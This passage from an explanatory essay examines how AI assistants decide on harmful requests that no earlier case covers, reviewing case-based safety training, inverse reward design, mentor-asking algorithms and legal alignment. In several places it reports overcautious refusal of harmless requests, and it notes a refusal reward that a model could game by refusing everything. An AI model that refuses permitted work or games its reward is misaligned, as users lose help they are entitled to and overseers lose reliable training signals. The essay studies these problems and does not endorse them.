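| LLaMA-3-8B | 44.4 / 19.4 | 78.3 / 62.3 | 72.2 / 55.6 |
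| LLaMA-3-70B | 33.6 / 39.3 | 58.5 / 51.1 | 55.2 / 38.8 |
| Deepthought-8B | 84.0 / 48.7 | 55.8 / 26.9 | 48.4 / 19.8 |

Cases again beat detailed rules throughout. But for LLaMA-3-8B, adding either to the prompt was much worse than adding neither. Both prompts also told the model to analyse the request before deciding, and a model that reasons poorly may wrongly conclude that it should answer a request it would otherwise have refused without analysis. Deepthought, which is built to reason, improved a great deal. It even resisted the reworded requests better with cases in its prompt than after training on replies written using the cases. However, these prompts reduced helpfulness much more than training did.

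### What did the cases contribute?

Jin and colleagues conclude that models generalize better from varied cases than from a fixed list of rules. They think a long list makes a model look for the listed hazards and overlook others. Their results support the narrower conclusion that a short prompt with cases produced better training data than a long prompt with rules.

The experiment didn't test brief rules without cases, so the improvement could come from the cases or from not giving a small model a long and complicated policy. In the samples of reasoning that Jin and colleagues print, the model doesn't cite any earlier case, as a court following precedent would. For example, when it declines to name an untraceable poison, it refers to possible harm and to the law.

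The two sets of training examples also differed in quality. GPT-4o had checked the replies written with detailed rules, but the set written with cases still contained bare refusals and some harmful answers. In one example about spying on a roommate with a hidden camera, the "analysis" is only a refusal. Because bare refusals were so effective against harmful requests, those left in the case-based set may explain part of its advantage over detailed rules.

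The printed example of a failure also doesn't fit the explanation about hazards missing from the list. Someone asks about the techniques of professional assassins. With detailed rules in the prompt, LLaMA-3-8B classifies the request as outside the prohibited activities and answers it. Violent crime is the first item on the list, so the model misapplied a rule that covered the request. With cases in the prompt, it refuses, but only after writing in its analysis that it will give an informative response. Jin and colleagues count this reasoning as correct, even though the refusal contradicts it.

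The results are even weaker evidence about unseen harms, because the researchers didn't hold out any category of hazard from training, although some categories were almost absent. Only 11% of LLaMA's replies written with detailed rules passed the GPT-4o check, so the researchers repeated requests to reach 500 examples. At most 257 of the requests were distinct, and just one concerned weapons of mass destruction. Separate results for that category would have been a useful hint about whether the training transfers to hazards it barely covered, but the paper reports only totals.

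Jin and colleagues' own method, case-augmented deliberative alignment, replaces imitation with reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to each harmful request, again with brief rules and cases in the prompt, and receives a reward for each one:

- −1 if it answers
- 0 if it refuses without giving any reasoning
- 1 if it refuses after writing some reasoning

The reward doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning. All the training requests were harmful, so a model could earn the full reward by refusing everything with a few words of explanation. To discourage this, the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

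The method worked well for LLaMA. The trained model answered 20.4% and 8.1% of the reworded requests, fewer than after training on bare refusals, and 89.1% of the harmless look-alikes, slightly more than before training. Deepthought also became more helpful, but it still answered 76.2% and 23.0% of the reworded requests, far more than after training on bare refusals. The researchers didn't train a model with detailed rules and the same reward, so the reward may explain the improvement, rather than the cases.

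### Who would run a case law for AI?

Even if models learn better from cases, someone has to choose the cases. In the Washington group's repositories, experts decide which facts to vary. Caputo, who has since worked with the group, objects that this narrows the range of possible norms before the public sees any cases. He would let the public choose the principles, have a language model generate situations where they apply, and ask people to judge the results.

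Written rules have this difficulty too. When Anthropic invited about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution, participants submitted more than 1,100 statements, which someone at the company still had to sort. According to He and colleagues, some statements contradicted each other, and others were unserious or harmful.

People will also decide similar cases differently. Feng and colleagues suggest that a question on which people take no firm stance makes a weak precedent. Leaving such questions out would make a repository more consistent but would also remove many of the informative requests near the boundary of a norm. Chen and Zhang avoid some conflicts by keeping separate precedents for each community. An assistant that serves everyone would then need a way to determine which community's precedents apply.

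Several legal scholars think existing law can answer some of these objections. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out that companies write most of the specifications that now guide AI systems, with little public scrutiny. Democratic law ideally comes from open and accountable institutions, so they propose that AI systems should comply with the law that would apply to a person in the same position. When countries' laws conflict, they look to the established rules for choosing between them, but they leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make that choice.

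Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, argues that statutes and court decisions already contain solutions to many alignment problems, in a form that models can learn from. For example, an assistant that books a hotel room should put its user's interests ahead of its developer's commission, as the law requires of a human agent. It also must not blackmail the hotelier to get a cheaper rate, even if the user wouldn't mind.

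This answers the objection about legitimacy well where the law has settled the matter, but it helps less with many requests that an assistant should refuse. Telling a stranger an address that anyone can look up is legal in many places, so an assistant could answer {P,L} without breaking the law. Kolt and colleagues accept this kind of limit and describe legal compliance as a lower bound that other alignment methods must supplement.

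Using existing law would also reduce the work of maintaining cases, which could be considerable for a separate body of AI cases. If the researchers varied five facts in each of the 33 seed questions, one at a time, and wrote three versions for each fact, they would have 495 new questions. With five replies to each, people would have 2,475 replies to judge, and more if the researchers also varied facts in combination. Some decisions would also go out of date as a community's standards changed.

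Feng and colleagues reply that a repository isn't tied to any particular model, so developers can reuse it when they replace one. Relying on public law would save more work, because courts and legislatures already maintain it. But courts decide only the disputes that people bring to them, often after someone has been hurt. An assistant that depended on court decisions alone might have no precedent for a new kind of harmful request until answering one had already caused harm.

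## What should a system do when no earlier case covers a harm?

The assistant's three decisions don't cover a request to piece together someone's daily movements from public posts ({T,L}), but it still has to respond. The best response depends on the chance p that answering would do harm, and on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a needless refusal counts as a loss of 1 and a harmful answer as a loss of 50. The average loss is then 50p for answering and 1 − p for refusing, so the assistant should refuse if p is above 1/51, or about 2%.

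None of the decisions involves T, so they can't supply p. The developer has to choose a default for such requests. The assistant could refuse them, answer them, ask someone, or work out what its known refusals protect and decide on that basis.

### Caution

A robot that takes its reward function literally will treat anything the function doesn't penalize as harmless. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the function as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind.

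Their main example is a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot has to reach a target. The designer, Alice, imagines maps that are 70% dirt and 30% grass, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and discourages driving on grass, but she doesn't think of lava. The robot then has to cross new maps on which 5% of the squares are lava, and if it follows the reward literally, it may drive through them.

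Inverse reward design assumes that Alice probably chose a reward that works well on her own maps. Let w be the true weights of the terrains and r the reward she wrote down. Then

P(r | w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ(r))

Here φ(r) lists how much of each terrain the robot crosses on the training maps if it follows r, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for every possible w. The training maps contain no lava, so the lava entry in φ(r) is zero whatever reward Alice writes. Her choice reveals nothing about lava's true weight, and the robot stays as uncertain about it as it was at the start. The same thing happened to the weight of T in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and the mathematics is nearly the same. One of the paper's approximations has the robot run IRL on imaginary demonstrations of behavior that follows Alice's reward on the training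 maps.

Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot off the lava. Suppose each step reduces the reward by 1, the direct route takes 6 steps and crosses one square of lava, and a detour takes 9 steps. The robot assigns equal probability to lava being worth −20, 0 or +20. The average is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward takes the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot sample many possible reward weights and choose the route with the best worst case. The worst case is −26 for the direct route and −9 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

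In the simplest tests, the robot had a separate feature for lava, and this method reliably avoided it. The researchers then removed that feature, leaving the robot only 50 noisy measurements of each square. The method still worked almost as well when Alice's reward was a function of the raw measurements. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as a target. A safety system that sorts every request into a fixed list of categories could make the same mistake, for example by filing the timeline under "public information".

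Caution makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. It would take the detour even if the unfamiliar square held a pot of gold. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, found that cautious robots sometimes stayed close to where they started, a failure known as "blindness to success". Some of these robots subtracted a penalty for uncertainty instead of planning for the worst case. Liampas warns that if the penalty is too large, such a robot could choose an action known to be harmful over a good one with uncertain results.

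How cautious the assistant is about {T,L} also depends on its prior. In the IRL example, answering was worth 1 plus the weight of T. If the prior for that weight has a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of 100 sampled weights is typically about −2.5, so answering is worth about −1.5 in the worst case and the assistant refuses. With a standard deviation of 0.3, answering is worth about +0.25 in the worst case, so the assistant answers.

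Giving refusal a fixed value of 0 also favours refusing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a worst-case planner will choose an option fixed at zero unless the alternative is better under every sampled weight. Their robots did best when they compared each route with typical behaviour in training instead of with zero. Refusing can also do harm, for example when someone hiding from a violent former partner wants to know what their own posts reveal about their routine.

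### Permission

The opposite default is the legal maxim that whatever the law doesn't forbid is allowed. In English law it applies to private individuals, while public bodies need legal authority to act. The maxim protects people from punishment under rules they couldn't have known, which is a good reason to have it but doesn't show that everything unlisted is harmless. The law also contains general duties, such as the duty to take reasonable care not to injure others, so it forbids many acts that no statute mentions. A list of refusals includes no such duty unless the developer adds one.

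Philosophers call this default natural liberty. They call the reverse default residual prohibition, where whatever isn't permitted is forbidden. In *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, Gaus and Nichols ran learning experiments to find out when people adopt each one. As in the experiment about mice and barns, people who had learned prohibitions tended to infer natural liberty, and people who had learned permissions tended to infer residual prohibition. In later experiments, Nichols and Gaus found that people who had learned one rule of each kind still tended to infer natural liberty.

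Rules about what someone *must* do are more ambiguous. Stegall and colleagues told 40 other adults that the mice must visit the red barn and the yellow barn. The adults mostly thought the green barn was not forbidden, rating it 2.68 on average on a scale where 6 meant forbidden. But 23 of 33 children aged 4 to 6, given similar rules, said it was not okay for a mouse to go there. Similar rules can therefore lead different learners to opposite defaults for cases the rules don't mention.

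Refusals resemble a list of prohibitions, and approved answers resemble a list of permissions. If a language model reasoned like the adults in these experiments, it would answer {T,L} after training only on refusals, refuse it after training only on approved answers, and probably answer it after training on a mixture.

There are two reasons to doubt this prediction. First, participants in the farm experiments read that the mice's rule book had only two rules, so they could reasonably treat the list as complete. A developer can't promise that a set of refusals is complete. Second, fine-tuning doesn't use the developer's reasons for choosing the examples, and training on too many refusals tends to make a model refuse harmless requests rather than treat everything else as permitted.

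It is therefore safer for a developer to state the default and test it on requests with unfamiliar features than to expect a system to infer it from the balance of refusals and answers.

### Asking

An assistant that can ask for help doesn't have to guess. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove when asking is enough to keep an agent safe. Their agent faces N situations in turn, and in each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all N situations. An agent that takes 1,000 actions, each with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe, has only a 37% chance of avoiding it throughout.

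The agent never observes these probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor. The goal is for its chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's as N grows, while the share of situations in which it asks falls towards zero.

This requires advice to carry over between similar situations, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action a in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. For some constant k and any two situations x and y,

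|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(y))| ≤ k × (the distance between x and y)

If k is 0.1 and the situations are 0.2 apart, applying one situation's advice to the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 2 percentage points.

Even with this assumption, asking can fail if the mentor's behaviour is too complicated. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that rarely asks is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. They divide the situations into many small sections and choose the right action in each section independently. Suppose an agent faces a million situations spread over 30,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions. It knows nothing about at least 29,000 sections, so it guesses wrong in about half the situations there. With k = 1, each wrong guess has only about a 1 in 120,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent makes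 about 480,000 wrong guesses, so it has a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The guarantee holds if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of policies that an agent could learn in a setting where no mistake is catastrophic. The algorithm then combines two habits:

- It scores the candidate policies, asks the mentor at random moments, and marks down the policies that disagree with the reply.
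- Before it acts, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor chose the action it is now considering. If it can't find one, it asks.

The scoring limits the number of mistakes, and the search for a similar situation limits how dangerous each mistake can be. The second limit disappears without local generalization. If anything except the mentor's exact action is fatal, an agent that rarely asks the mentor can't rule out a fatal mistake, even when the family of policies is simple.

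Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the guarantee to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some steps can't be undone. They say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it may ask for help far too often. If d numbers describe each situation, their upper bound on the number of questions asked over N situations grows in proportion to N^((2d+1)/(2d+2)). Ignoring constant factors, that is about 32,000 questions in a million situations when d is 1, and about 530,000 when d is 10.

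The algorithm also has to measure similarity perfectly. In the paper's example, spots on an X-ray that are 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a learner that compared only the widths would wrongly treat them as alike. Similarly, an assistant that doesn't represent T can't tell {T,L} from the answered request {L}, so it answers without asking.

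In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found this kind of blindness in an agent trained on the video game CoinRun. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agent learned to run right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it.

The researchers let the agent ask an expert for its next move whenever it was unsure what to do. This helped, but the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better for the same number of questions. To find out why, the researchers trained two helpers on the test levels to decide when to ask. One saw the screen, and it asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other saw only the agent's internal representation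 of the screen. It asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, which suggests that the agent didn't represent the coin at all. A language model's training text covers far more than its safety training rewards, so the model is less likely to miss a feature like T completely, but it may still fail to treat the feature as a reason to ask.

A developer can also have the system ask its questions before release. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), a designer tests a program that books flights. It correctly picks a nonstop flight for 7 dollars, so she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalize overnight flights. Inverse reward design leaves it uncertain whether she minds overnight flights. The new method has her choose between a reward that would book an overnight flight for 6 dollars and one that would book a daytime flight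 for 8. She chooses the second, so avoiding the overnight flight must be worth more than 2 dollars to her. In simulations, a series of such questions led to much better choices in new situations than inverse reward design alone.

In Liampas's simulation, the robot kept asking its designer questions after deployment, as new features appeared. It needed about 40 belief updates to reach the best possible performance, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. However, the simulated designer answered using the true reward, which a real designer wouldn't know.

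A national court in the European Union can also ask for help, by pausing a case and referring a question about EU law to the Court of Justice. If its decision can't be appealed, it normally must refer the question unless the Court of Justice has already answered it or the answer is obvious. This is much like asking a mentor only when no similar situation is on record. But the Court of Justice gives a reasoned ruling that other courts must follow, so one question can settle many cases. The mentor in these models only shows what to do in one situation, and the advice is reliable only for situations close to it. Developers could get more from each question by also asking the mentor for a reason.

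A reference to the Court of Justice often takes more than a year, and few users would wait even an hour. The assistant therefore needs a temporary response while it waits. The mentor also has to understand the danger, because the agent is only guaranteed to be nearly as safe as the mentor. If the mentor sees a timeline as just a summary of public posts, asking won't prevent the harm.

### Reasoning from purpose

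The assistant could instead ask what its known refusals protect and whether the new request threatens the same thing. Lawyers often read rules this way. In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule should cover a fast electric scooter if its purpose is to keep people safe, but it may not if its purpose is to keep the park quiet. Judge Cardozo reasoned similarly about the Buick when he asked why the law had protected people from mislabelled poison and badly built scaffolds.

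This approach can handle a new, unclassified feature as long as the assistant can identify what the feature makes possible. A timeline may show that someone leaves the gym alone at nine every Tuesday. Decision 1 was the refusal to give a hostile asker a listed home address. If its purpose was to stop people from being tracked down, the same purpose supports refusing the timeline. Language models have learned a good deal about what people do with information, so they can reason this way better than a robot in a grid world can.

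The danger is choosing the wrong purpose. Decision 1 might also have been meant to keep homes private, or to deny help to hostile people. Neither purpose gives the assistant a reason to refuse {T,L}, since the request doesn't concern a home and the asker isn't known to be hostile. The CoinRun agent had the same problem. "Run right" and "get the coin" led to the same behaviour in every training level, so more levels of that kind would not have helped.

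Better examples would make the developer's concern clearer. A refusal to give a stranger someone's listed home address ({P,L}) would show that hostility wasn't the only concern, but not whether the developer cares about homes or about people being tracked down. If the developer also refuses to say which hotel a person is staying in this week, but provides photographs of the inside of someone's house with no clue to where it is, the concern is probably about people being tracked down. The developer can also explain the purpose, although the experiments on training with explanations suggest that a few contrary examples may override the explanation.

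Even when the assistant correctly identifies the purpose behind earlier refusals, applying it too broadly can lead to unnecessary refusals. A band's tour dates tell strangers where to find the singer, but refusing to share them would be unreasonable because the band published them so that people would come. The posts used to compile a timeline were usually published for other purposes. The assistant therefore has to weigh the harm a refusal would prevent against the reasons for answering, as it would with a familiar request.

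### The four answers to {T,L}

| Approach | Answer | What the assistant needs to know | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | Refuse, unless even the worst case looks acceptable | That T is unfamiliar, and how bad it could be | Refuses harmless new requests |
| Permission | Answer | That no known refusal covers the request | Helps with any harm that nobody has listed |
| Asking | Do what the mentor says | That T is unfamiliar, and who would understand the risk | Asks too late or too often, or gets bad advice |
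| Purpose | Refuse if the aim is to stop people from being tracked down | What the refusals protect, and what a timeline makes possible | Picks a purpose that fits the old decisions but not the new request |

Permission is the only approach that doesn't depend on the assistant noticing T, but that is because the assistant would answer either way.

A developer can combine these approaches. The assistant can reason from purpose to get a rough estimate of p, then use it to choose between answering, asking and refusing. Suppose that asking has a loss of 0.5 and always leads to the right decision, while the other losses are as before. Answering then has the lowest expected loss if p is below 1%, asking if p is between 1% and 50%, and refusing if p is above 50%. An assistant that is unsure which purpose is right, and so puts the chance of harm at 30%, should ask about the timeline. If nobody is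 available to reply, it should refuse, because 30% is far above the 2% at which refusing becomes better than answering.
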